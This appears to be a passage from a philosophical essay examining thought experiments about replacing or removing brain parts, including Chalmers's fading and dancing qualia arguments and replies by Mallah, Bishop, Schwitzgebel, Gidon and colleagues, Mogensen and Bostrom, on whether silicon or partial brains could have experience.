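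The wording of the neuronal version of the theory could sometimes exclude the device. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* quotes a description of the workspace as "a network of neurons with long-range axons", the fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex. Given what Dehaene and Naccache say about machines, this reads more naturally as an account of how brains broadcast than as a definition, which would exclude a chip from the workspace however well it broadcast.

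It is also hard to say when a broadcast has taken place. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* notes that the meaning of broadcasting is not very clear in terms of information theory. In the addition example, if the carry reaches every processor and the digits reach only one, it is reasonable to say that the device has broadcast the carry. It is less clear what to say if different fragments of the sum reach different processors and no processor gets them all.

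The evidence for the theory is also mixed. Ferrante and colleagues designed their experiment with its supporters. The theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second was generally missing. The weak results for the direction of faces also counted against the theory, because people plainly see which way a face is pointing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the researchers declined to give a verdict and that the theory's supporters have published their own reading of the data. These results mainly count against the claim about the prefrontal cortex, and someone could still place the workspace elsewhere in the brain.

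### Zuboff's scattered brain

The idea that a piece of brain cannot tell where its signals come from is older than Mallah's paper. In Arnold Zuboff's short story *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists keep a dying man's brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. After an accident splits the brain into its two hemispheres, they consider connecting the halves with wires, but the signals would arrive slightly late. Instead, they fit each half with a cartridge that plays the impulses the other half would have sent. Neither half then needs the other, so the scientists can keep one in a laboratory across town and see no reason to run both on the same day.

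At each stage a worried colleague named Cassander asks whether they have dropped something essential to having an experience, such as the halves being close together or activity in one really causing activity in the other. The others ask how either hemisphere could know the difference, and add that a mouth connected to the brain would report that the man was having fun. Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant. The project collapses when one attendant works out that a single neuron of each type, firing once, should be enough for every possible experience, and that such neurons are firing in everyone's head anyway.

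No part of the brain can register a change, but Zuboff's scientists are wrong to infer from this that the experience has not changed. Mallah starts with the same fact and concludes that experience has shrunk without anyone noticing. He also has another reason, since his surgeon destroys the missing parts, whereas Zuboff's scientists keep them running elsewhere. The tissue's inability to register a change is compatible with either conclusion.

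Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, updated the story using extensions of existing neuroscience techniques. They imagine recording every impulse in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. Then they play the recording back into the same neurons, overriding the neurons' own activity. Next they block all the synapses, and finally they cut out the visual cortex and keep playing the recording into both pieces. The neurons fire as before at every stage, and the woman's finger presses the button.

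Gidon and colleagues find nothing in workspace theory that rules out her being conscious throughout, even with her visual cortex somewhere else, since the pattern of firing that makes up a broadcast is still there. A supporter of the theory could reply that firing counts as a broadcast only if one part of the brain causes changes in another. That seems a natural reading of the word, but Gidon and colleagues ask what would justify the requirement, apart from the wish to avoid concluding that a scattered brain is conscious.

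### Are Mallah's premises sound?

Mallah says the partial brain he describes needs "highly specific and normally improbable" signals. A brain that had merely lost its connections would receive nothing like them. Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* reports that disconnected brains probably enter a strange form of deep sleep. So something has to supply the signals, and the choice of source matters.

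A recording would work for a single run. But if the recording is of 23 plus 45 and the surgeon asks for 27 plus 45, it supplies no carry, and the partial brain gives the tens digit as 6 instead of 7. To keep working, the recording would have to match everything that happened to the patient. In their comments on *The Story of a Brain*, Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter make this point about Zuboff's cartridges, which they compare to a box that supplies a television with ten channels of invented but realistic programmes. They think that in practice only the real world contains enough information for such a match.

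The other way to get the signals right is to compute them. To give the right signals for any question the surgeon asks, a source has to add the units digits. It is then an artificial part doing the missing tissue's work, and the surgeon is performing a replacement again. A functionalist will say that the sum is complete again, because the hybrid has added 3 and 5 even though the living tissue has not. Mallah's case is therefore pure removal only if the signals come from a recording or from luck, which is legitimate to imagine, though the real operation does not rely on luck.

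The living tissue would be in the same state either way. With the recording, it holds the content "nothing to carry", which is true only because someone chose a recording that matched the question. What it receives does not depend on an addition now in progress. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, used a small computer model to show that such a difference need not be visible in the activity itself. They recorded five simulated neurons responding to a green light, then attached a controller that would force the neurons to repeat the recording. When they showed the model the green light again, the controller had nothing to correct and injected no current, and the neurons fired exactly as they would have without it. But with the controller attached, they would have fired that way for a red light too, so the system was no longer computing anything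 about the colour.

Mallah's claim that judgement survives the loss of vision also depends on where the signals come from. Mark Bishop had earlier described replacing the parts of a brain with ones that run through a fixed sequence of states, and Chalmers answered that this would gradually destroy the patient's beliefs. If so, a patient whose visual system was a recording might have no belief about whether they could see, rather than a false belief that they could. Mallah replies that this answer is inadequate when the belief centre is intact and only other areas have changed. He is right that every cell in the judgement module would be present and working. But part of what makes its state a belief about *red* may be that the state normally depends on the colour of what is in front of the patient, and a recording breaks that connection. An ordinary replacement device preserves it, because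 the module's state will change if the surgeon swaps the tomato for a lime, so the judgement is more secure there than in Mallah's own case.

He also says that the partial brain does not have the visual experience it believes it has. This assumes that seeing red requires the visual system's own activity, not just its output. Someone who accepts workspace theory can deny this, because on that theory the patient is conscious of red if a living workspace receives the signal for red and broadcasts it, even without a visual cortex. The addition example is more convincing because no remaining tissue holds the 3 and the 5. The remaining tissue does hold "red", so the loss of visual experience does not follow from the loss of the digits.

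Mallah is a functionalist, but he thinks his argument gives opponents of functionalism a reply to the argument from gradual replacement. They can say that only the living part of the patient has experience, and that this experience becomes more partial as the devices take over, without anyone noticing. Gradual replacement would then show nothing about which materials can support experience.

The patient's reports don't seem to be evidence of what the replaced part is made of. The remaining biological part is in the same state whether its neighbours are neurons, chips or a recording, so it behaves the same way in each case. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that if consciousness depended on biology rather than information processing, no experiment could ever detect the loss of consciousness.

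But Mallah's partial brain differs from the hybrid in function as well as material. The hybrid has a part that adds 3 and 5, and that would have sent a different carry if the digits had been 7 and 5, while the partial brain has no such part. A functionalist therefore has a reason, independent of the patient's reports, to say that experience shrinks in the partial brain and not in the hybrid. Mallah's argument makes it credible that experience could shrink unnoticed when parts of the brain are missing. It cannot establish whether a working substitute would prevent the loss, because his surgeon never puts one in.

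## Chalmers's argument that experience cannot fade unnoticed

Chalmers considers a patient whose brain parts are replaced with working substitutes, and argues that this patient's experience almost certainly stays as rich as it was. Mallah's surgeon, by contrast, removes parts of the brain without replacing them.

When Chalmers wrote, the debate had reached a stand-off. Block had imagined the population of China organized to do the work of a brain's neurons, and thought it bizarre that a mind should result. Searle had said that water pipes with the right organization would not be conscious. Chalmers gave such reactions little weight because a mass of neurons does give rise to experience, which he found no less strange. He set out to show that anyone who denies that a functional isomorph has experience must accept something very implausible about the stages between a human brain and the isomorph.

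### From the robot to Joe

His argument starts by granting what he wants to refute. It can be set out in seven steps.

1. Suppose that a silicon robot is a functional isomorph of a conscious person but has no experience.
2. A series of small replacements leads from the person to the robot and preserves the functional organization throughout.
3. Somewhere in the series, then, experience either stops at a single replacement or fades away over many.
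4. If it stopped at a single replacement, the laws of nature would contain a sudden break unlike any other we know of.
5. If it faded, there would be a halfway patient who was conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. It is very implausible that such a patient could exist.
7. So the robot very probably has experience after all.

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, condenses the argument into two premises: if absent qualia are empirically possible, so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not empirically possible. "Absent qualia" refers to a functional isomorph, a system with the same functional organization as a conscious being, that has no experience. "Empirically possible" means possible under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers grants that one can describe such a system without contradiction, just as one can describe a world where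 Einstein was wrong, but he denies that our world contains any.

Chalmers calls the halfway patient Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but Joe experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and he feels only the mildest twinge where the original person would have a throbbing headache. Joe says he sees several shades of red, and his visual system still tells the wavelengths apart, but the shades look much the same to him. Because he is a functional isomorph of the original person, he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judgement depends on function, he also believes what he says.

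The blurring of the shades matters to the argument because, if Joe kept every distinction until they all vanished together, his experience would have stopped suddenly. Some philosophers think step 3 leaves out a possibility. Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience could fall while its quality stayed the same, and Mogensen suggests that it could become indeterminate whether the patient has any experience.

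### Could experience stop at a single neuron?

If replacing one neuron could end all experience, the surgeon could switch back and forth between that neuron and its chip, and all the patient's experience would stop and start with each switch. Any threshold for this, whether 50 per cent of neurons replaced, 25 per cent or some other figure, would also be arbitrary. The surgeon could even replace parts of the neuron in stages, until replacing just a few molecules ended all experience.

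The blinking may be less absurd than it sounds. According to Mogensen, some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps because we would experience nothing during them. But a brain that switches on and off many times a second goes through large changes in activity each time, and replacing one neuron with a chip causes no such change. The appeal to the laws of nature is therefore a better reason than the apparent absurdity of blinking to doubt that experience would stop suddenly.

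One objection is that small causes often have large effects, as when one more lorry brings down a bridge. Chalmers replies that in such cases the large effect still develops continuously, through intermediate values, and usually builds up from many smaller effects. The bridge, for example, sags before it falls. If experience behaved like that, it would still fade, though quickly.

Sebastián and Martínez tried to improve on the bridge in 2024 with an equation, which Mogensen discusses. Let H be the vividness of a person's experience, and let L rise and fall with the number of active neurons. They suppose that vividness changes over time according to

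dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Vividness can settle only where the right-hand side is zero. When L is 0, it can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, that level sinks gradually to about 0.71. If L falls any further, vividness can settle only at zero, so it collapses. A patient whose experience is still quite vivid could therefore lose a tiny number of additional neurons and soon have no experience at all.

Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness follows this equation. He adds that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, so it changes continuously, as Chalmers said it must. Both points seem right. But an opponent could use the equation to make Joe easier to accept. Nobody could stay halfway for long, because past the threshold vividness keeps falling until it reaches zero. A patient who was badly wrong about his experience for a few seconds would be less troubling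 than one who was wrong for years.

### Is anything wrong with Joe?

Experience also fades in ordinary life as people fall asleep, and it presumably becomes simpler as one goes back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites. Chalmers observes that functioning changes along with experience in these cases. A drowsy person does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences, unless they have started to dream, and then they may really be having intense experiences. Dogs have less rich colour experience than we do and are worse at telling colours apart. Joe would be an exception, because his experience fades while his functioning stays the same.

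Chalmers argues that a case like Joe's is implausible because conscious beings can generally judge their own experience accurately when they are neither distracted nor irrational. He sets aside people who deny their own blindness because their ability to form beliefs is damaged, while Joe's is intact. Joe is thoughtful and sensible in conversation, draws reasonable inferences and has no psychiatric disorder. For him to be so wrong about his own experience, consciousness and cognition would have to be disconnected to a degree that Chalmers thinks we have no reason to expect.

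Block objected in a 2023 book to the claim that Joe has no "functional pathology". As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes Joe uses for introspection are misfiring completely, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers replies in effect that Joe's processes work as well as the original person's because the two have the same functional organization. But this assumes that functional organization determines whether someone is healthy, which an opponent has no reason to grant.

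A vending machine that checks the weight and size of coins will accept a metal disc that matches them. The machine has then failed at its purpose, which is to tell money from scrap, even though every part works exactly as it does with a real coin. Whether it is faulty depends on whether we judge it by its parts or its purpose. Block can say the same about Joe's introspection, if the purpose of introspection is to detect experience.

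Chalmers could drop the word "pathology" and rely on the description of Joe as attentive, sensible and good at reasoning. We expect people like that to know whether they have a headache, but everyone on whom we base this expectation has had a brain made of living tissue. A functionalist will think it arbitrary to limit the expectation to such people, while a defender of the biological view will think we should expect that limit if tissue matters. Joe therefore counts against the biological view, but how strongly depends partly on what one believed before considering his case. Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, though he finds Joe bizarre enough that he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

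### Why it is not a heap argument

The sorites paradox starts with a heap of a million grains of sand. The premise is that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying it repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The argument for silicon experience can look like the same faulty reasoning: the patient is conscious, replacing one neuron never ends consciousness, and so the robot is conscious.

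Chalmers's objection is to the case of Joe, a patient in the middle of the series, and does not rely on the claim about one neuron. It would work equally well if the series had only three patients. He allows that experience could in principle dim to nothing, in which case some replacement might take the patient from the faintest experience to none. Sorites arguments go wrong by treating a matter of degree as all or nothing, whereas Chalmers accepts the degrees and asks what the patients in the middle would be like.

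Chalmers does not claim to have proved his conclusion. He does not expect proof in this area, since nobody can disprove even the hypothesis that only one being in the world is conscious. He compares Joe to Schrödinger's cat, which seems to be both alive and dead in a physicist's thought experiment. The cat did not show which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some do so more easily than others. An opponent can keep the biological view by accepting that someone like Joe is possible, or by accepting a discontinuity in the laws of nature.

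Functionalists also have to accept an uncomfortable consequence. Chalmers points out that the surgeon could replace the neurons with tiny people instead of chips, each doing one neuron's job. The tiny people could then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one of them did all the work. By the same reasoning, the resulting system of one clerk and many pieces of paper would have the patient's experiences, although the clerk would not, just as a single neuron does not. Readers who find this harder to believe than Joe's case may reject the conclusion and accept instead that experience could fade unnoticed.

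### A switch between two circuits

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that the robot experiences something. The robot might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers cannot rule this out by appealing to the patients partway through the replacement. They might see shades of purple, but they need not be wrong in the way that Joe is, because their reports that two colours look different or that a colour is intense would still be true.

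Chalmers therefore uses another argument, which he calls dancing qualia. Suppose that he sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. Divide the series between them into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. If D is the total difference between the two experiences and d₁ to d₁₀ are the differences across the ten stages, then

D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀,

so at least one stage must make a difference of D/10 or more. If, say, red and blue are fifty just-noticeable steps apart, some stage changes the experience by at least five steps. Anyone who had both experiences in turn and was paying attention ought to be able to tell them apart.

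Chalmers considers two neighbouring stages that differ by that much. He imagines himself as the patient at the earlier stage, calls the patient at the later stage Bill, and supposes for simplicity that Bill sees blue. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has neurons, in no more than a tenth of the brain. A surgeon now installs a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the circuit to the rest of the brain.

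Before the switch is flipped, Chalmers sees a red apple, and the backup circuit has no effect on him. Afterwards he is physically almost the same as Bill, so he should see a blue apple. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple should turn from red to blue and back again. But his functional organization is the same in both positions, so he does not jump, exclaim or lose his train of thought, and he notices no change even though he is looking straight at the apple.

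The switch is much like the pushbutton that Moravec's surgeon hands to the patient. Moravec simply said that the patient should experience no difference. Chalmers gives a reason to believe this, which is that a rational person paying full attention would otherwise be missing a real difference.

He adds that if this could happen with chips, it might be happening to all of us now. The molecules in a brain change constantly while its cells go on doing the same jobs. Someone who thinks that experience depends on what the brain is made of, as well as on what its cells do, has to explain why these changes don't alter our experience of colour without our noticing. A defender of the biological view can answer that the new tissue is still alive. That answer works if experience depends on the tissue being alive, but not if it depends on some finer chemical detail that varies from day to day.

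### What the switch leaves open

The figure of one tenth is a compromise. If the switch exchanged half the brain, one might reasonably say that it created a new person, whose failure to notice any change would be unsurprising. Chalmers thinks that 20 or 25 per cent might be acceptable. With four or five stages instead of ten, the total difference that could build up in steps too small to notice would be smaller, though a very mild difference would still be possible.

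Replacement in ten stages leaves somewhat more room for a change to go unnoticed. Between dark red and a slightly darker red there might be nine intermediate shades, with no two neighbours distinguishable. If the robot saw the darker red, all ten stages could pass unnoticed without anyone being irrational or inattentive. Chalmers replies that colour experience probably depends on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, the surgeon could exchange that whole area at once, and any difference large enough to notice would have to appear in a single flip.

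He admits other exceptions:

- Experience might change at the edge of the visual field, where the patient is not attending. It would then have to change back whenever the patient attended to it.
- It might depend on how fast the system runs, since a circuit that runs at the wrong speed cannot simply take over in a normal brain.
- It might depend on the person's past. Perhaps someone born in the southern hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the north sees red, and no switch can change where a person was born.

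Chalmers finds none of these attractive, and it is hard to disagree. They are consistent with the argument, but nobody has much reason to believe them apart from a wish to avoid its conclusion.

The dancing argument also applies to a robot with no experience, since at some stage between the person and the robot, the switch would make colours go from vivid to tepid and back. In 1995, Chalmers thought this case was more convincing than Joe's because the change is so sudden and striking. According to Mogensen, by 2010 Chalmers regarded the fading argument as the stronger of the two.

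The later ranking has some merit. To notice that an apple has changed from red to blue, the patient has to compare it with a memory, which may be wrong. Joe's mistake doesn't depend on memory, because he says that the uniforms look vivid to him now when they do not.

### Can introspection see past the signals?

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks we should expect mistakes of this kind. In his deliberately simplified picture, a single module handles introspection. It queries the visual areas about whether an experience of red is occurring and produces a judgment based on the signals they return. If a surgeon replaces the visual areas with chips designed to return the same signals, the module will produce the same judgment even if the experience has gone.

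He compares this with looking at a green tree in good light, when human vision is reliable. If someone replaces the tree with a red one and adds a device that turns the red light green on its way to the eye, the viewer will say that the tree is green. Nobody would conclude from the viewer's good eyesight and attention that the tree really is green.

One might object that what a person experiences depends on what the module itself represents, and that introspection is therefore unlike looking at a tree. Schwitzgebel then imagines the surgeon exchanging the biological and silicon versions of the module. The two versions represent red in the same way functionally but come with different experiences, and the patient has no concept or memory with which to notice the difference. He thinks something similar happens on a small scale when a person sees one shade of maroon, blinks, and sees a slightly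 different one without noticing. He thinks it is up to Chalmers to show that no mixture of these two explanations will work for more realistic models of introspection.

The maroon example is weaker than the tree example, because someone who misses a change of shade can put two paint cards side by side and see it. The patient with the switch can never do an equivalent test. Chalmers can therefore accept Schwitzgebel's account of how the mistake would arise and still find it incredible that there could be large differences in experience that the person having them could never detect.

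But Schwitzgebel has removed part of the reason for finding the mistake incredible. Chalmers describes a rational person missing something in plain view. If introspection works through signals that the replacement leaves unchanged, being more rational or more attentive would not help the person notice the change. The remaining support for Chalmers's argument is a preference for a simpler world, in which experience and judgement go together. Schwitzgebel agrees that such a world would be more elegant, and he has argued for a similar conclusion on other grounds, but he doubts that elegance will persuade someone who already suspects that the two can separate. He had also asked, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2022), why anyone who distrusts the finished robot's reports should trust those of a patient halfway through the replacement.

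### Would a recording have experiences?

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, tries to show that the fading argument proves too much. He starts with a simple machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel has three positions and turns to the next one every second, unless someone applies a brake. A lamp lights when the wheel stops at one of the positions. A full description of the machine includes what it does in each position, both with the brake off and with it on.

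Suppose we know that the brake will stay off for the next six seconds. The wheel will go through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and what it would have done with the brake on does not affect this run. A counter that clicks from 1 to 6 can match the run if we read 1 and 4 as the first position, 2 and 5 as the second, and 3 and 6 as the third. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even a rock passes through enough different states for such a reading, so if matching the run were enough for experience, a rock would have every possible experience.

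Chalmers and others answer that the counter and the rock do not run the program. If someone had applied the brake, the wheel would have stopped, but the counter would have kept clicking. Facts about what would have happened in other circumstances are called counterfactuals.

Bishop replies with a series of imagined robots. The first has the functional organization of a conscious being, and it stares at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. Its input is fixed in advance, so Bishop can delete the branches of its program that it will not take, removing more of them in each successive robot. The last robot can only run through a single sequence of states. Every robot in the series goes through those same states and gives the same reports.

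If the clockwork robot has no experience of red, the experience must have faded or stopped somewhere in the series. But each deletion removes only something the robot was never going to use. Bishop finds it implausible that this could dim the experience, so he concludes that the clockwork robot's experience is the same as the original's. In that case a rock could have it too. He takes that to be absurd, so he rejects the assumption that running a program can produce experience.

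*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, the abstract of a talk whose speaker rejects this conclusion, explains why it should worry a physicalist. If counterfactuals matter, two systems could differ in experience even though they differ only in states that neither enters. Bishop counts such differences as non-physical, but it isn't obvious that he should. A fire alarm with a cut wire is physically different from a working one, even when there is no fire and both are silent. Deleting a branch from a robot's program likewise changes its memory or wiring.

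Mallah's restatement uses an artificial brain instead of the robot and replaces its working parts with parts that run through a fixed sequence. Chalmers replied to Bishop that such changes gradually destroy beliefs. But the fading argument depends on the beliefs surviving, since the absurdity is that they would be so wrong. If they disappear along with the experience, no one is mistaken in the way Joe is, and experience can fade without absurdity.

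Bishop had tried to block this reply by imagining that the link to the robot's camera breaks, so that its program receives the picture of a red square whatever is in front of it. The robot has lost its sensitivity to colour, but its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be unchanged too. Chalmers answers that a blind person also fails to respond to light but can still think different things depending on what else happens, which the clockwork robot cannot do. On his view, this ability of the thinking itself to go differently is what matters.

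That is a fair answer for the clockwork robot as a whole, but Mallah's objection was about a patient whose centres of judgement are intact. When only the toy brain's vision module is a recording, Chalmers has three options. He can say that the patient still experiences red, which concedes that counterfactuals do not matter in the vision module. He can say that the experience is gone and the judgement is wrong, which makes the patient another Joe. Or he can say that the judgement is no longer a belief about red.

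The last option is the most promising, but Mallah points out that opponents can use it too. If a belief can disappear while every cell in the judgement module works normally, a defender of the biological view may say that chips also destroy beliefs. Chalmers can distinguish the cases, because a good chip keeps the link between the judgement and the colour, which a recording breaks. This difference matters if belief depends on what a system would do, but an opponent who ties belief to living tissue will not accept that theory. The fading argument therefore works only against people who already accept a functional account of belief.

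Mallah doesn't think that experience survives in the recordings. He regards Bishop's series as equivalent to his own partial brains, in which experience shrinks unnoticed, so he sees no need to claim that experience persists to avoid concluding that the patient is mistaken.

### Living neurons that replay a recording

In the 2022 thought experiment by Gidon and colleagues, electrodes play the recording back into the woman's own neurons. The electrodes make each neuron fire, so its neighbours no longer influence it. At least until the cutting starts, the replay therefore keeps the biology but removes the cause and effect between neurons. Gidon and colleagues contrast this with replacement by microchips, which does the reverse.

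| Procedure | What carries the activity | Activity during the run | If the input were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, in Chalmers | Chips | Same pattern | Responds as the brain would |
| Deleted branches, in Bishop | The robot's own computer | Same sequence | Carries on regardless |
| Replay, in Gidon and colleagues | Living neurons | Same impulses | Carries on regardless |

The replay poses a problem for the view that the firing of neurons is enough for experience. If the woman stops seeing green as soon as the replay begins, then the same cells have fired in the same way once with the experience and once without it. If she still sees green, Gidon and colleagues ask why disconnecting or scattering the neurons should make any difference, since the connections had already stopped affecting the firing when the electrodes took over.

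Theories of consciousness disagree about when she would lose the experience. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by all the ways the parts of a system could affect one another, so it implies that she loses the experience as soon as the replay starts. The theory therefore agrees with Chalmers rather than Bishop about whether counterfactuals matter. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that she keeps the experience until the surgeon moves part of the brain and changes the field. Gidon and colleagues think that Searle's view leaves the matter open, because he does not say which of the brain's causal powers produce experience. The relevant power might involve how impulses travel along nerve fibres, which they still do during the replay.

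They also compare the brain with the heart. If electrodes replayed the activity of every heart muscle cell, the heart would pump blood even if the cells didn't influence one another. Likewise, replaying a stomach's muscle contractions and secretions would digest food. If brain activity produced experience in the same way, replaying that activity should produce experience too. Anyone who denies this has to explain why cause and effect between the parts matters for experience but not for pumping. A functionalist can answer that experience is a process like calculation, which does depend on cause and effect between the parts, since a calculator that displays 68 whatever one types is not adding.

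Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual implants might one day bear on the question. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see simple patterns. If experience depends on neurons affecting one another, adding electrodes would improve sight only until they began to prevent this, and then the patient would start to see less. But if the electrodes produced exactly the activity of normal sight, the rest of the brain would receive the usual signals, and the patient would still say that the picture was clear.

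## How experience might end while the reports stay the same

If the fully replaced brain has no experience, then according to Chalmers's dilemma the patient's experience either stopped when a single neuron was replaced or faded while the patient was badly wrong about it. Several philosophers and scientists have described other ways it might end, and they disagree about what the patient is undergoing when half the brain has been replaced.

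When half of the brain's neurons have been replaced, it can matter which half. The surgeon might have replaced neurons at random all over the brain, or started with those that handle vision. For simplicity, suppose that visual neurons make up exactly half of the brain, though the real share is far smaller. A surgeon who started with vision would at that point have replaced all the visual neurons and no others.

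### When it is indeterminate whether there is experience

Mogensen's reply to Chalmers starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, much as water is the liquid form of H₂O. A liquid made of other molecules would not be water, even if it were just as good to drink. Suppose a patient is watching a basketball game while a surgeon replaces their neurons with devices that preserve the brain's organization. The pattern of activity keeps its form, so the patient never moves to a different pattern of brain activity and never has a different experience, such as a duller view of the game. But it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is still *brain* activity, because the word "brain" has no precise cutoff for how much of the active matter must be neural.

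Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, at 50 per cent it may be indeterminate whether the patient has E, though it is determinate that they have no other experience. It would then be indeterminate whether they experience anything. Near the end of the operation, it becomes determinate that they experience nothing.

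No single replacement takes the patient from definitely having E to definitely lacking it, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a reasonable standard for calling something brain activity could require any share of neural matter from 30 to 80 per cent. On a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism, a sentence is true only if every reasonable standard makes it true, and it can be closer to the truth the more standards do so. When the surgeon has replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 90 per cent is still neural, which meets every standard, so the patient has E. With 40 per cent replaced, the hybrid meets three-fifths of the standards, and with 50 per cent replaced, it meets two-fifths. In both cases "The patient has E" is neither true nor false, but it is further from the truth at 50 per cent. With 90 per cent replaced, the hybrid meets none of the standards, so the patient lacks E.

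The series also contains nobody like Joe, who definitely has dull experiences but believes they are vivid. The patient at 50 per cent may still insist that they are conscious, but Mogensen does not think this adds any difficulty. Chalmers bases his claim about reliable introspection on observing conscious beings, and there are no uncontroversial borderline cases to generalize from. Anyone who denies that the finished robot has experiences has also already accepted that something can wrongly insist it is conscious.

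All this assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and Searle both doubt. Mogensen answers that life evolved from single cells to human beings in very small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life would be incredible. He adds that insisting on a sharp line comes close to begging the question, because the biological theory identifies experience with brain activity, and "brain activity" is obviously vague. It is still very hard to imagine a patient for whom there is no fact about whether the lamp looks like anything. But this may be only weak evidence against borderline cases, since imagining someone's experience always means imagining a definite one.

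### A sentence written ever more faintly

Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, one standard for brain activity is the right one, and E stops when a single neuron is replaced. Even supervaluationists have to accept that *some* replacement ends E, though they deny that this is true of any particular replacement. Mogensen therefore also argues that a sudden end would not be absurd.

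He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but as long as the sentence can be read, it still describes bright yellow socks. Eventually the pencil leaves too little on the paper to make a sentence, and the description is gone. An experience might end in the same way. Whatever carries its content would decay gradually, but the content would stay the same, with the lamp looking as bright as ever at 50 per cent, until nothing was left to carry it.

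If so, it is not surprising that the patient misses the decay. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually attend to the blue of the sky instead. Mogensen needs to claim only that noticing anything else about the experience is rare or difficult. Failing to notice that the carrier had decayed would then be very different from failing to notice that the colours had turned murky.

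The analogy makes it easier to understand how a tiny change could end something vivid. It works best for sights and sounds. With a headache, what the experience represents is harder to separate from how it feels, so we can be less confident that one could decay without the other.

### If the visual neurons go first

The order of removal creates a problem for Mogensen. If the surgeon has replaced only the visual neurons, the neurons for hearing and touch are all still alive. A biological theory would presumably imply that the patient definitely hears the surgeon's voice and definitely has no visual experience, yet still describes the lamp. That patient would be at least as badly mistaken as Joe.

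To avoid this result, Mogensen assumes that conscious brain activity is *holistic*. The activity that encodes a sound is conscious only as part of a larger pattern that binds sounds, sights and everything else into one overall experience. The patient therefore cannot keep the hearing and lose the vision. They have all of E if the larger pattern counts as brain activity, and none of it if the pattern does not. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether they hear anything.

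The assumption follows from a biological theory combined with phenomenal holism, the view that each part of a person's experience is conscious only because the whole is. One argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains why a person's experiences at any moment belong to a single overall experience. Chalmers himself accepts the view, with some caveats.

Mogensen argues that the assumption is consistent with cases where damage to the visual cortex leaves people blind but still able to hear normally. In their brains, the larger pattern is entirely neural and its content leaves out vision, whereas in the patient with visual devices, the content includes vision and silicon carries part of the pattern.

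This reply implies that the patient still has all of E, including the look of the lamp, after every visual neuron has been replaced, as long as the devices are a small enough share of the whole for it to count clearly as a brain. Silicon would then be contributing to visual experience, which would be surprising if a biological theory were true.

Suppose the devices make up a large enough share that it is indeterminate whether the patient hears the surgeon's voice. If the surgeon switches them off, the patient becomes like someone with a damaged visual cortex. The remaining pattern is entirely neural, so the patient definitely hears the voice. Switching the devices back on would make it indeterminate again, although the auditory tissue is alive and working throughout. A committed holist could accept this, but it is hard to believe.

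In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his reply. The version published in 2025 omits that remark and argues against his opponents instead. People who accept holism, as Chalmers does, cannot use the fading argument to refute biological theories. Many who reject it favour a theory like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, which holds that activity confined to the visual areas is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for introspection, so on Lamme's theory even healthy people might be unable to report some of their experiences, which undermines Chalmers's claim about introspection.

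Mogensen allows that the fading argument may survive his objection, since at least one philosopher has argued against holism without relying on a theory like Lamme's. His objection is therefore a bigger problem for Chalmers, who accepts holism, than for others who might use the argument.

### Less of the same experience

Bostrom (2006) suggests in *Quantity of experience* that the patient might have less experience without the experience becoming dimmer. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and if the universe is infinite, so that every possible brain state occurs somewhere anyway, nobody could cause any pain.

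Bostrom asks whether, if there can be one or two of the same experience, there can also be a fraction of one. He imagines a computer built from unreliable parts, running a program that would produce an experience on a reliable machine. One of its parts is an AND gate, which should output 1 when both inputs are 1 and output 0 otherwise. This gate gives the right output with probability 0.99. That probability is a basic property of the gate, not the result of a reliable mechanism that occasionally breaks down.

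If a run takes 1,000 such operations, the probability that all of them go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Suppose they all do. The computer has then gone through the same states as a reliable one, but it is not obvious whether it has really run the program.

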